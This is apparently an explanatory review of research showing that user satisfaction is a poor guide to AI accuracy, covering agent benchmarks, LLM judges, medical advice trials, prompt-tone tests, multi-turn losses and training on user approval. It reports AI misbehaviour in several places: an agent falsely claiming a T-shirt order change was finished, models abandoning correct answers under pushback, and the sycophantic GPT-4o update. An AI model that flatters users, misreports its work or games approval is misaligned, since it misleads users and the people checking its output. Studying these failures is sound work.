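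One crippled configuration, which had to stop after six steps, never completed a task, yet its average human rating was 4.64 out of 7, the second highest of the 12 configurations. A conversation that breaks off early can seem helpful up to that point. But the other three crippled configurations got the three lowest averages, so the raters did notice some of the damage.

With only 40 satisfying conversations, the true failure rate among them could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 72%. The correlation between satisfaction and success across all 150 conversations is better evidence. It was −0.147, with a plausible range of about −0.30 to just above zero, so a strong positive link is very unlikely in these transcripts.

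The raters' instructions probably contributed to this result. The researchers asked them to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics" and warned them that an agent can feel great to use without solving the problem. The raters might have judged success better if asked to guess whether the task had succeeded. However, their separate ratings of how helpful the agent seemed were no more closely related to success.

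### A judge that sees the goal and the actions

For the larger set of conversations, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge in two roles. As a shopper, it read only what a customer would see and rated how the conversation felt. As a supervisor, it also saw the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls (its commands to the database), and graded whether the agent followed company policy and resolved the task. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

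| Rater | Failures among approved conversations | Failures among all conversations | Chance of scoring a success higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (150 transcripts) | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.44 |
| Shopper (main experiment) | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |
| Supervisor (main experiment) | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |

The supervisor's approval was associated with half the risk of failure. Of the 1,460 conversations it approved, 292 (20%) had failed. The supervisor was also strict, since nearly half of the conversations it did not approve had succeeded.

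The supervisor's advantage over people is also smaller than it appears in the table, because the rows cover different sets of conversations. On the 150 transcripts that people rated, 30 of the 63 conversations the supervisor approved had failed (48%), compared with a base rate of 57.3%.

Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on the evidence it is given, not on its capability. Access to the goal and the tool calls very likely helps, but the supervisor also had different instructions from the shopper, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the evidence from that of the instructions.

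The researchers often compare failure rates with a fixed 20% ceiling, which can mislead. In one test, they replaced Claude with GPT-5.4 as the simulated customer. The failure rate among conversations that the customer approved rose from 52.9% to 69.8%, and they present this as the same gap appearing with a different simulated customer. But the failure rate among all conversations also rose, from 68% to 79%. With both simulated customers, approved conversations failed less often than average.

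### Good at ranking, poor at close calls

The supervisor's average scores put the 25 agents in nearly the same order as their actual success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Yet when two agents' success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, it preferred the worse agent 31% of the time. These results are compatible because most pairs were not close:

| Difference in success rate | Pairs | Worse agent preferred |
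|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 points | 87 | 27 (31%) |
| 10 points or more | 211 | 2 (1%) |
| All pairs without a tie | 298 | 29 (10%) |

A judge that is often wrong about individual conversations can still rank agents well, because each agent's average covers about 150 conversations and many of the errors cancel out. An agent that succeeds 84% of the time will almost always get a better average than one that succeeds 35% of the time. But when two agents are only three points apart, the remaining error can easily be larger than the difference.

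Some of the 31% may be due to chance rather than the judge's errors. Suppose one agent's true success rate is 80% and another's is 77%, and each has 150 conversations. Even if every outcome were checked correctly, the worse agent would come out ahead about a quarter of the time by chance. The 31% estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 50%, the rate a coin toss would give.

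Close calls matter because companies usually face them when choosing between two versions of a good agent. The researchers found that averaging four judges didn't help. Refusing to rank agents whose scores were too close roughly halved the error, to 14.8%, but left more than half of the close pairs undecided.

Across the 25 agents, the researchers' published averages give a rank correlation of about 0.84 between the shopper's satisfaction and actual success. This also complicates their statement that satisfaction carries "essentially no information about task success". Weak models fail more often and also tend to write worse conversations, so average satisfaction can distinguish good models from poor ones even if a single rating reveals almost nothing about whether that conversation succeeded.

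The gap of 3 or 4 points between long-standing and newer Claude users is also small. Anthropic's far larger sample reduces random error, but not any bias the judge may have towards one group's transcripts. The Amazon study appears to contain such a bias. Its supervisor gave a GPT-5.4 configuration that succeeded 74% of the time a higher average rating than a Claude Opus 4.6 configuration that succeeded 87% of the time.

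### Retail, airlines and mathematics

The task had failed in 24.1% of the retail conversations that satisfied the customer and in 62.1% of the airline ones. The study also includes mathematics tutoring conversations from another benchmark, SimulatorArena, which people rated for satisfaction. Of the 31 they rated at least 8 out of 10, 12 (38.7%) were incorrect.

These rates don't show where satisfaction is most misleading, because the study doesn't report the overall failure rate for any of the three. For example, if 62% of all airline conversations failed, a satisfied rating was uninformative there, but if 80% failed, it was somewhat informative. The tutoring figure is also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 24% to 56%.

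A person can miss a failure even when they have all the evidence. In one tutoring conversation, a student has to find the total number of passes when eleven players each pass a ball to every other player three times. The tutor correctly works out that each player makes 30 passes, which gives 330 in total, but then congratulates the student on an answer of 165. The person rating the conversation gave it 10 out of 10, while Claude Opus 4.8, in its stricter role, gave it 1 out of 7.

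In a retail conversation, by contrast, a reader of the visible text could not have found the error. A customer wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to a small purple shirt. The agent reported that both changes were complete, but it had left one order unchanged. The human raters gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7, and even the supervisor, which could see the tool calls, gave it full marks. The agent had made 12 of the 13 required tool calls correctly, but the benchmark gives no partial credit, so it counts some nearly complete tasks as failures.

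#### When the customer should be refused

A conversation can also count as a success when the customer doesn't get what they asked for. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, gives a correct refusal under company policy the same pass as a completed request. An agent that breaks the rules to grant a refund may therefore please the customer but fail the check, while one that correctly refuses may pass but annoy the customer. Such cases would lower the correlation between satisfaction and success and could explain why it was slightly negative in the Amazon study, but Bodhwani and colleagues don't report how many there were.

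#### Real people in place of simulated customers

In the Amazon study, a model played the customer and the human raters read somebody else's chat. Customers might judge their own conversations differently. Zhou and colleagues instead had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and rate their own conversations. They still found the benchmark's score "largely orthogonal" (mostly unrelated) to the quality people perceived.

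The participants followed a script, though, and had no real order or flight at stake. Other researchers have also found errors in the tasks and scoring of this version of the benchmark, which could weaken any link between its scores and people's ratings.

The same study suggests that simulated customers make agents look better than they are. The simulated customers were more cooperative than people and less likely to push back when the agent made a mistake. Models also rated the conversations too highly. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale, so the shopper in the Amazon study may have approved some conversations that a real customer would not have.

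### Medical answers and lay readers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied medical answers using real people rather than simulated customers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, they had GPT-3, a much older model, answer 150 questions from an online health service. Four physicians rated the answers, which the researchers then sorted into high accuracy (56%) and low accuracy (44%). In one experiment, 96 people read ten questions, each with an answer from a doctor or from GPT-3, without knowing which.

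| Readers' judgment | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy, out of 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory, out of 5 | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice, out of 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers rated the high-accuracy AI answers above the low-accuracy ones in every row, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With only 30 answers of each kind, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The study is good evidence that people often approve of poor medical answers, but weaker evidence that they can't tell poor answers from good ones.

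If readers saw 100 high-accuracy and 100 low-accuracy AI answers, they would judge 95 of the high-accuracy answers and 87 of the low-accuracy ones valid. Low-accuracy answers would make up 48% of those judged valid, close to their 50% share of all the answers. They would make up 72% of those judged invalid (13 of 18). A reader's disapproval would therefore be more informative than their approval, but readers would disapprove of only 18 of the 200 answers.

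The accuracy labels were also imperfect, and some of the answers labelled low accuracy may have been reasonable. An answer could get this label because most physicians chose "maybe", meaning its advice was debatable or depended on the situation. The physicians also knew a machine had written the answers. When Shekar and colleagues asked other physicians to rate answers without naming the source, their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between the AI's answers and the doctors'.

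In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (NEJM AI, 2025), participants imagined being the patient and read a single reply. Participants in a later Oxford trial instead asked chat models their own questions about medical scenarios. Someone who actually had the symptoms might read more carefully, or might be too relieved by a reassuring answer to question it.

### Satisfaction with whole platforms

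Users' satisfaction with a whole product is an even less direct measure of accuracy than their rating of one answer. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users of seven chat platforms in late 2025, recruiting mainly through online technology communities. Average satisfaction was 3.80 out of 5 for Claude and 3.78 for both ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

The survey didn't measure accuracy, so these averages don't show that the three were equally accurate. They also don't show that users were equally satisfied, because only 45 people rated Claude and 40 rated DeepSeek, and the data are compatible with a true difference of 0.4 points in either direction. Users complained most often about false or invented statements, which came up in 22% of the 170 comments about frustrations, so accuracy matters to users when they notice a mistake.

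Daily ChatGPT users rated their satisfaction at 3.89, compared with 3.28 among less frequent users. People who had used it for longer also tended to be slightly more satisfied. Awan and colleagues note that dissatisfied people may use the product less or leave.

Ratings differed most by which product people had used first. Those whose first chat model was ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while those who came from another product rated it 2.82. Both groups were rating the same service, so their expectations or reasons for choosing it probably explain much of the gap.

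### When satisfaction should follow accuracy

Satisfaction should be a better guide to accuracy when users can check the result before they rate it. Suppose a share $f$ of all tasks fail and users notice a share $d$ of those failures in time. If users who notice a failure are never satisfied, and everyone else is equally likely to be satisfied, then

$$P(\text{failed} \mid \text{satisfied}) = \frac{f(1-d)}{1-fd}$$

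If 40% of tasks fail and users notice none of the failures, 40% of satisfied ratings will go with a failed task. That share falls to 25% if users notice half of the failures, and to about 6% if they notice nine in ten.

The share of failures that users notice depends on the task and on whether they check the result. A broken Dockerfile is easier to spot than a wrong inflation rate. The customer with the T-shirts could have checked his orders, but if he trusted the agent's report, he would have found the mistake only when the wrong shirt arrived, long after any rating he gave at the end of the chat. Users who check can still miss a failure, because a program that runs without an error message may calculate the wrong total.

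If experienced users check answers more, they will rate the same answers differently from newcomers. In the example, users who notice half of all failures are satisfied a fifth less often than users who notice none. From the ratings alone, they would seem to be getting worse answers, even though their satisfied ratings would be more trustworthy.

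## Experiments that change what the user does and keep the task fixed

When a usage log shows a gap in scores between engaged users and the rest, the users may have been different to begin with, or the scores may reflect approval instead of accuracy. An experiment can rule out both explanations. A researcher takes questions with known answers and writes each one in two ways, for example with and without an insult. The researcher sends both versions to the same model and marks the replies against the answer key.

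People who insult chatbots may well differ from people who don't, but here the same researcher writes both versions. Nobody rates the replies, so a flattering or long-winded answer earns nothing extra. In the notation used earlier for the gap between users, the experiment records both $Y_i(1)$ and $Y_i(0)$ for every question $i$ and averages the difference over $n$ questions:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\big)$$

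Researchers usually send each version several times to average out the randomness in a model's replies. The drawback of these experiments is that they test the researcher's questions, which may be unlike anything a real user would ask.

### Tone, threats and tips

Many users believe that a model tries harder if they are polite to it, threaten it or promise it money. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) is the best-known test of politeness. It used 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, history and science, each written in five tones. The very polite versions began with phrases such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the very rude ones with "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" GPT-4o answered every version ten times. Its accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% for the very polite versions to 84.8% for the very rude ones.

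A difference of four percentage points on a 50-question test is two questions. The researchers found it statistically significant, but their significance test compared ten runs on the same 50 questions. The result was therefore repeatable on those questions but may not hold for others. ChatGPT's Deep Research feature also wrote the questions and the answer key, so some of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

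Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the test in February 2026 for a longer study with the same main title. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy both times.

| Tone | 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

The steady rise seen in the first study was gone, and very rude prompts beat very polite ones by only 0.4 points. A difference that small gives users little reason to insult ChatGPT.

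The 2026 study also used 570 questions from MMLU, a standard test that covers 57 school and professional subjects, and added flattery and threats to the tones. One threat was "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you."

| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 80.3% | 78.0% | 71.2% |
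| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 72.6% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by about one. Flattery was the worst tone for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which scored 60.5% with it, but made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash. No tone was best for all four models, so a habit that improves answers from one product could worsen answers from another.

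Even the large effects may depend on how the model is asked to answer. In a newer experiment, reported in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) had the same four models reason step by step before choosing an answer. GPT-5-nano scored between 86.2% and 87.0% in every tone, and slightly higher with threatening prompts than with neutral ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's range across tones shrank from more than 12 points to 3. The researchers had also reworded the threats and insults, which may explain part of the change.

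Tone had a much larger effect on the length of the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote 80% more in reply to polite prompts than to neutral ones, and was slightly less accurate (87.7% against 88.3%). Since people who vote between two answers tend to favour the longer one, a polite user might well be more satisfied with these answers. The extra length could also help explain why *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) found that polite prompts raised the average quality of responses by up to 11%, though not consistently across languages and models. Its quality score covers eight features, including clarity, depth and readability, but not accuracy.

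#### Single questions and averages

Averages can hide large effects on single questions. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, from the Wharton School, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question." They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each version of 198 very hard science questions 100 times.

GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with one of the two wordings than with the other. On another question, the same wording did 63 points worse. The researchers selected these as the largest of 198 differences, so they exaggerate the typical effect, but chance alone would almost never produce gaps this large in 100 attempts.

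Over the whole set of questions, the differences between "please" and "I order" nearly cancelled out. The researchers counted how many questions GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each got right in every attempt, in at least 90% of attempts, and in a majority of attempts. Only one of the six comparisons between the two wordings was statistically significant. On the majority count, GPT-4o mini scored about six points higher with "please", while GPT-4o scored slightly higher with "I order", a difference that was not significant.

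This can mislead users who learn from experience. Suppose someone gets a wrong answer, adds "please" and gets a right one. The word may have made the difference on that question, but it is about as likely to hurt as to help on the next. After a few such successes, the user would add "please" out of habit without getting better answers overall.

An instruction about answer format had a clearer effect. The standard prompt included an instruction to reply in the form "The correct answer is" followed by the model's choice. Without that line, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 attempts fell by 9 percentage points, and GPT-4o mini's fell by 12. The share right in most attempts hardly changed, so the line made the models more consistent without giving them more correct answers overall.

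The idea that offering a model a tip improves its answers spread on social media. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) took it from a post there and tested offers of $1 to $1,000 on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The Wharton team tested both tips and threats in the third report of its series, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (2025). Neither generally had a significant effect on overall scores, although scores on individual questions again rose in some cases and fell in others.

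### Who the user seems to be

A prompt can also reveal things about the person who wrote it. A user may mention a degree or a job, or write in a way that suggests English is a second language. A product with stored memory may supply such details when the user doesn't. An experiment can add these details to a prompt without changing the question.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan and colleagues put a short description of the user before factual questions. They report that every model they tested did worse for users with less formal education, weaker English or both, and that the drop was largest for users with both. Claude also withheld information from less educated users more often. The models are now old, and few people describe their education before asking a question, but the experiment shows that the user's apparent identity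 can change the accuracy of an answer.

*Who's Asking?* (2025) later tested six models on five sets of questions, with descriptions that either fitted the question's topic or didn't. Descriptions that didn't fit usually lowered accuracy. In the worst case, on biomedical research questions, a model lost 55% of its original accuracy, a drop that would take a model from 70% correct to about 32%. On the same questions, descriptions that fitted the topic raised accuracy for almost all the models, but the gain was statistically significant for only three.

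This may happen because the model treats an irrelevant description of the user as a hint about what kind of answer to give. If so, a chat product that remembers its user is a gardener could do slightly worse on her tax question. The size of the effect in *Who's Asking?* varied too much between models and question sets to give a reliable estimate for any particular product.

Fluency is harder to isolate than a stated degree, because a less fluent prompt may also be less clear. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) turned 174,000 real requests for help with writing into about 191,000 variants that differed in features such as spelling, vocabulary and organisation, then compared the responses of 34 open-weight models. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but they mirrored the user's vocabulary and style of argument. Answers to the least fluent prompts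 were substantially worse.

Writing tasks have no answer key, so this result concerns quality, not accuracy. But the mirroring disadvantages people whose English is weak. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter because her English is plain and repetitive may get back the same kind of prose with the spelling corrected.

These experiments make it harder to tell whether a user gets better answers because of skill or because of who they are. A lawyer who writes fluent English and mentions her profession could get better answers on her first day, before learning anything about chat models.

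### Information spread over several turns

A user who knows what she wants can put everything into the first message, but many people start with a vague request and add details as they go. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how much this difference matters when the total information stays the same.

The researchers took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each one into pieces, which they call shards. One instruction is a problem about Jay, who can make 20 snowballs an hour, loses two to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages mention his sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60 and finally the melting. GPT-4o proposed most of the splits, and the researchers checked and edited them.

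Each of 15 models then received the task in three ways: as the original instruction in one message, as a bulleted list of all the pieces in one message, and as the pieces one at a time. In the third, GPT-4o mini played the user, chose which piece to reveal next and worded it to fit the conversation. The bulleted list tested whether splitting the instruction lost information. Models scored about 95% as well on the list as on the original, which suggests that lost information was not the main reason they did badly when the pieces came one at a time.

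Performance fell by an average of 39% when the pieces came one at a time. Every model lost accuracy, including the best ones. The table gives GPT-4.1's scores out of 100.

| Task | Original instruction | Bulleted list | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
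| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The 39% is a relative loss, averaged over tasks and models. A drop from 26.5 to 13.3 on summaries counts as a 50% loss, more than a drop from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python, even though the Python drop is larger in points.

#### Why the models lose their way

The snowball problem shows one way it can happen. A model that answers before hearing about the melting will divide 60 by 20 and get three hours. With melting included, Jay loses eight snowballs an hour, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. The model now has to discard its earlier answer, which is still in the context. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied too much on those first attempts. Longer replies tended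 to contain more assumptions. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead emphasizes the difficulty of inferring what a user means when the request keeps changing.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared each model's good runs (90th percentile of scores) with its bad runs (10th percentile). Good runs scored only 16% lower than they did with a complete instruction, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. A user could reveal the same facts in the same order on two days, get a correct program the first day and a useless one the second, and conclude that she had explained herself better the first time.

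Restating the whole request improves answers, and restating it in a new conversation improves them more. In a test on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it received the pieces of the request one at a time. Its score rose to 76.6 when a final message repeated all the pieces, and to 90.9 when they were all in the first message of a new conversation. The 14-point difference between the last two scores is presumably due to the old attempts remaining in the context.

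Users therefore benefit from putting their complete request in a single message. An analyst who measured engagement by the number of turns would rate the worse condition as more engaged, which is another reason to distrust conversation length as a measure.

#### Do newer models still lose accuracy?

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on the Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the article describes the new figure as relative to the bulleted list, while the original 39% was relative to the complete instruction. Relative to the list, the original loss would have been about 36%.

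*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also split complete questions into clues, and tested them on models that look up documents before they answer. Most became less accurate and less reliable over several turns, but at least one kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. Some of the others lost accuracy as soon as the researchers reworded the question as conversational clues, before the number of turns could have an effect.

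Tests with real questions give similar results. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' actual questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's average judge score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. This design is weaker because a patient's second question is different from the first and may be harder. The split instructions avoid this problem because the task is the same in every condition.

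### Challenging the answer

Because a challenge can overturn a right answer as well as correct a wrong one, a single figure for how often the model changes its mind mixes the two. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $c$ the share of wrong answers that a challenge corrects, and $h$ the share of right answers that it overturns. If the user challenges everything, accuracy changes by

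$$(1-a)\,c - a\,h$$

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a challenge corrects 30% of its wrong answers but overturns only 10% of its right ones. Challenging 100 answers then corrects six and overturns eight, a net loss of two right answers. Wrong answers are three times as likely to change as right ones, but there are four times as many right ones.

*Are You Sure?* (2023), which Laban wrote with other colleagues before the work on split instructions, tested ten models on classification questions and then challenged their answers with prompts such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 17%. Asking "are you sure?" adds no information about the question, so this result mostly reflects the models' readiness to back down.

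In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) disputed answers that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of all challenges and a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%. These shares depend on how many first answers were right. If half were right, the challenges would have corrected 87% of the wrong answers and overturned 29% of the right ones. If fewer were right, they would have overturned a larger share of the right ones.

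The form of the challenge also mattered in *SycEval*. A plain statement of disagreement produced the most corrections, while a rebuttal with a citation produced the most harmful reversals. A diligent user who finds a source and quotes it to the model may therefore make the answer worse if the source is unreliable.

Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to current products. The arithmetic still holds, and challenging answers indiscriminately becomes less worthwhile as models improve, because more of the answers are right to begin with and could be changed to wrong ones.

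Real users can choose which answers to challenge. In the example, suppose a user disputes only answers that look suspicious to her, and half of those are wrong. Out of 100 challenges, 15 wrong answers would be corrected and five right answers would become wrong. The benefit comes from her ability to spot mistakes, which depends on knowledge of the subject as much as on skill with chat models. An experiment in which every answer, or a random selection, is disputed doesn't measure the effect of this ability.

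### The Oxford medical trial

All of these experiments replace the user with a script. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues also used tasks with known correct answers, but had real people talk to the models.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the medical conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. Each participant got up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. An answer counted as identifying a relevant condition if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

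The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

Given the full text of a scenario, the models on their own named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models, but the groups did not differ significantly on the course of action.

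In their online summary, Bean and colleagues state that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". Their trial supports this for naming conditions but doesn't show it for deciding whether to see a doctor.

#### Where the right answer got lost

The transcripts show that the right answer got lost in two places.

| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
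| By the model, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The first loss, from about 95% to about 69% on average, happened during the conversation. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, though in seven of those 16 the participant mentioned more symptoms later. A person with gallstones may not know that the location of the pain matters. Small differences in wording could also have serious consequences. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario came from bleeding around the brain. The one who added that the headache had come on suddenly was correctly advised to seek emergency care, while GPT-4o told the other to lie down in a dark room.

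The second loss, from about 69% to under 34.5%, happened after the model had named a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so their selections were only slightly more accurate than the models' full lists. A better prompt wouldn't fix this loss, because these participants already had the right answer on the screen and didn't use it.

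Some participants recovered from a model's mistake. In one conversation, Llama 3 misread the symptoms of renal colic, and the participant steered it to the correct conclusion. In two of the 30 transcripts, however, the model began with a correct response and then added incorrect ones after the participant supplied more details.

People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes, although they were no better at choosing a course of action and worse at identifying the conditions.

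#### What the researchers randomised

The researchers randomised access to a model, so the comparison between each model's group and the control group is free of selection bias. They let participants choose how much to engage, requiring only that they send at least one message per scenario.

If participants who wrote long first messages chose the right course of action more often, the length of the messages might be the reason, or people who know which symptoms matter might both write more and judge better. Random assignment to GPT-4o doesn't separate these explanations, because the group included people with and without that knowledge. The researchers recorded education, medical expertise and experience with language models beforehand, which allows some adjustment, but a comparison within the group would have the same weakness as one based on a usage log.

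The trial also tested the models alone, and the result is a rough upper limit on what better descriptions could achieve. If every participant had pasted in the whole scenario, the models would presumably have named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. But three doctors wrote the scenarios as clear, orderly text, which people with real symptoms don't have available to paste.

### From the laboratory to live use

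The tones that researchers test are rare in practice. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a model classified how users addressed the AI in 250,000 conversations. It labelled 81.5% blunt, meaning terse commands with no softening words, 5.6% polite, 0.9% rude and 0.4% excessively deferential. Even if threats did lower some model's score by 11 points, they would have a negligible effect on any gap between groups because so few users make them.

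Simulated users are a larger concern because they can behave differently from people. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o playing the patient, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their scores on this measure were unrelated to people's scores on the same scenarios. The simulated patients were also unnaturally uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did.

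The simulated user in the experiment with split instructions was similarly idealised, since it always supplied every piece of information eventually. Real people leave some out, which is one reason Laban and colleagues think losses are larger in real conversations. But a real person who wants a program can also run it and report errors, so the experiment could either understate or overstate the losses.

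Benchmark questions also limit how much a user's skill can help. A multiple-choice question on economics already contains everything needed to answer it, so the user can improve little apart from the tone. Real requests often lack a crucial fact, such as the purpose of the spreadsheet or the date the pain began. Experiments that vary the information users supply are closer to real use, and they found much larger and more consistent effects than the experiments on tone.

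A behaviour can explain a gap between groups of users only if it affects the answers and one group does it more often. If putting everything in the first message raises accuracy by 30 points, and engaged users do so in 50% of their conversations while others do so in 40%, the resulting gap is three points. That is about the size of the gap between long-standing and newer Claude users on the same task, so a small difference in habits could be enough to produce it. But none of these experiments measured how often either group gives complete instructions. Long-standing users were slightly more likely to work over several turns, which would lower their accuracy if they were revealing the task bit by bit, but not necessarily if they were refining an answer to a complete request.

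## What happens when user approval is used in training

The experiments on prompts varied the user's words but kept the model fixed. Over months, users can also change the model, because some developers train on user ratings. If people give high ratings to answers that please them but are wrong, training on those ratings can make the next model more pleasing and less accurate. The developer could easily mistake the resulting rise in ratings for an improvement.

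### The training loop

Training on approval usually works like this:

1. Users rate answers, or show their approval in what they write next.
2. The developer trains a *reward model* on these reactions. This separate model reads a conversation and predicts how a user would react to the answer, so it can score answers that no user has seen.
3. The chat model writes several answers to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.
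4. The developer gives the new model to a random group of users and compares their ratings with those of people using the old one. This comparison is an *A/B test*.

Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike, so a difference in ratings must come from the models or from chance. But the ratings still measure approval, so if users gave flattering answers extra thumbs up in step 1, they will do so again in step 4, and the new model will get higher ratings even if its answers are no better.

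The notation used earlier for scores shows when accuracy falls. Approval is $aA + bP$, where $A$ is accuracy and $P$ is pleasingness, leaving noise aside. Developers rarely train on approval alone, so suppose that a share $\lambda$ of the reward comes from predicted approval and the rest from a direct check of accuracy. The total reward is

$$R = (1-\lambda)A + \lambda(aA + bP) = (1-\lambda+\lambda a)A + \lambda b P$$

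An answer that loses $x$ in accuracy and gains $y$ in pleasingness gets a higher reward than before if

$$\frac{y}{x} > \frac{1-\lambda+\lambda a}{\lambda b}$$

With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$, as in the earlier example, the threshold depends on $\lambda$ as follows.

| Share of the reward from approval | Pleasingness needed to make up for one point of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24 points |
| 30% | 7.3 points |
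| 50% | 4 points |
| 100% | 1.5 points |

The answer in that example lost 0.05 in accuracy and gained 0.20 in pleasingness, four times as much. Training would favour it only if approval made up more than half of the reward.

Accuracy doesn't have to fall, even with a large $\lambda$. If users run the code before they rate it, $a$ is high, and the easiest way for the model to earn approval may be to write code that works. Accuracy is most at risk where users can't check the answer and a small change of tone pleases them.

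### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

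The update had passed most of OpenAI's checks. It generally did well in offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and usage patterns, none of which would distinguish a flattering model from a more accurate one.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It weighed the testers' unease against the good results from users, decided to launch, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

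#### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI's update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, among other things.

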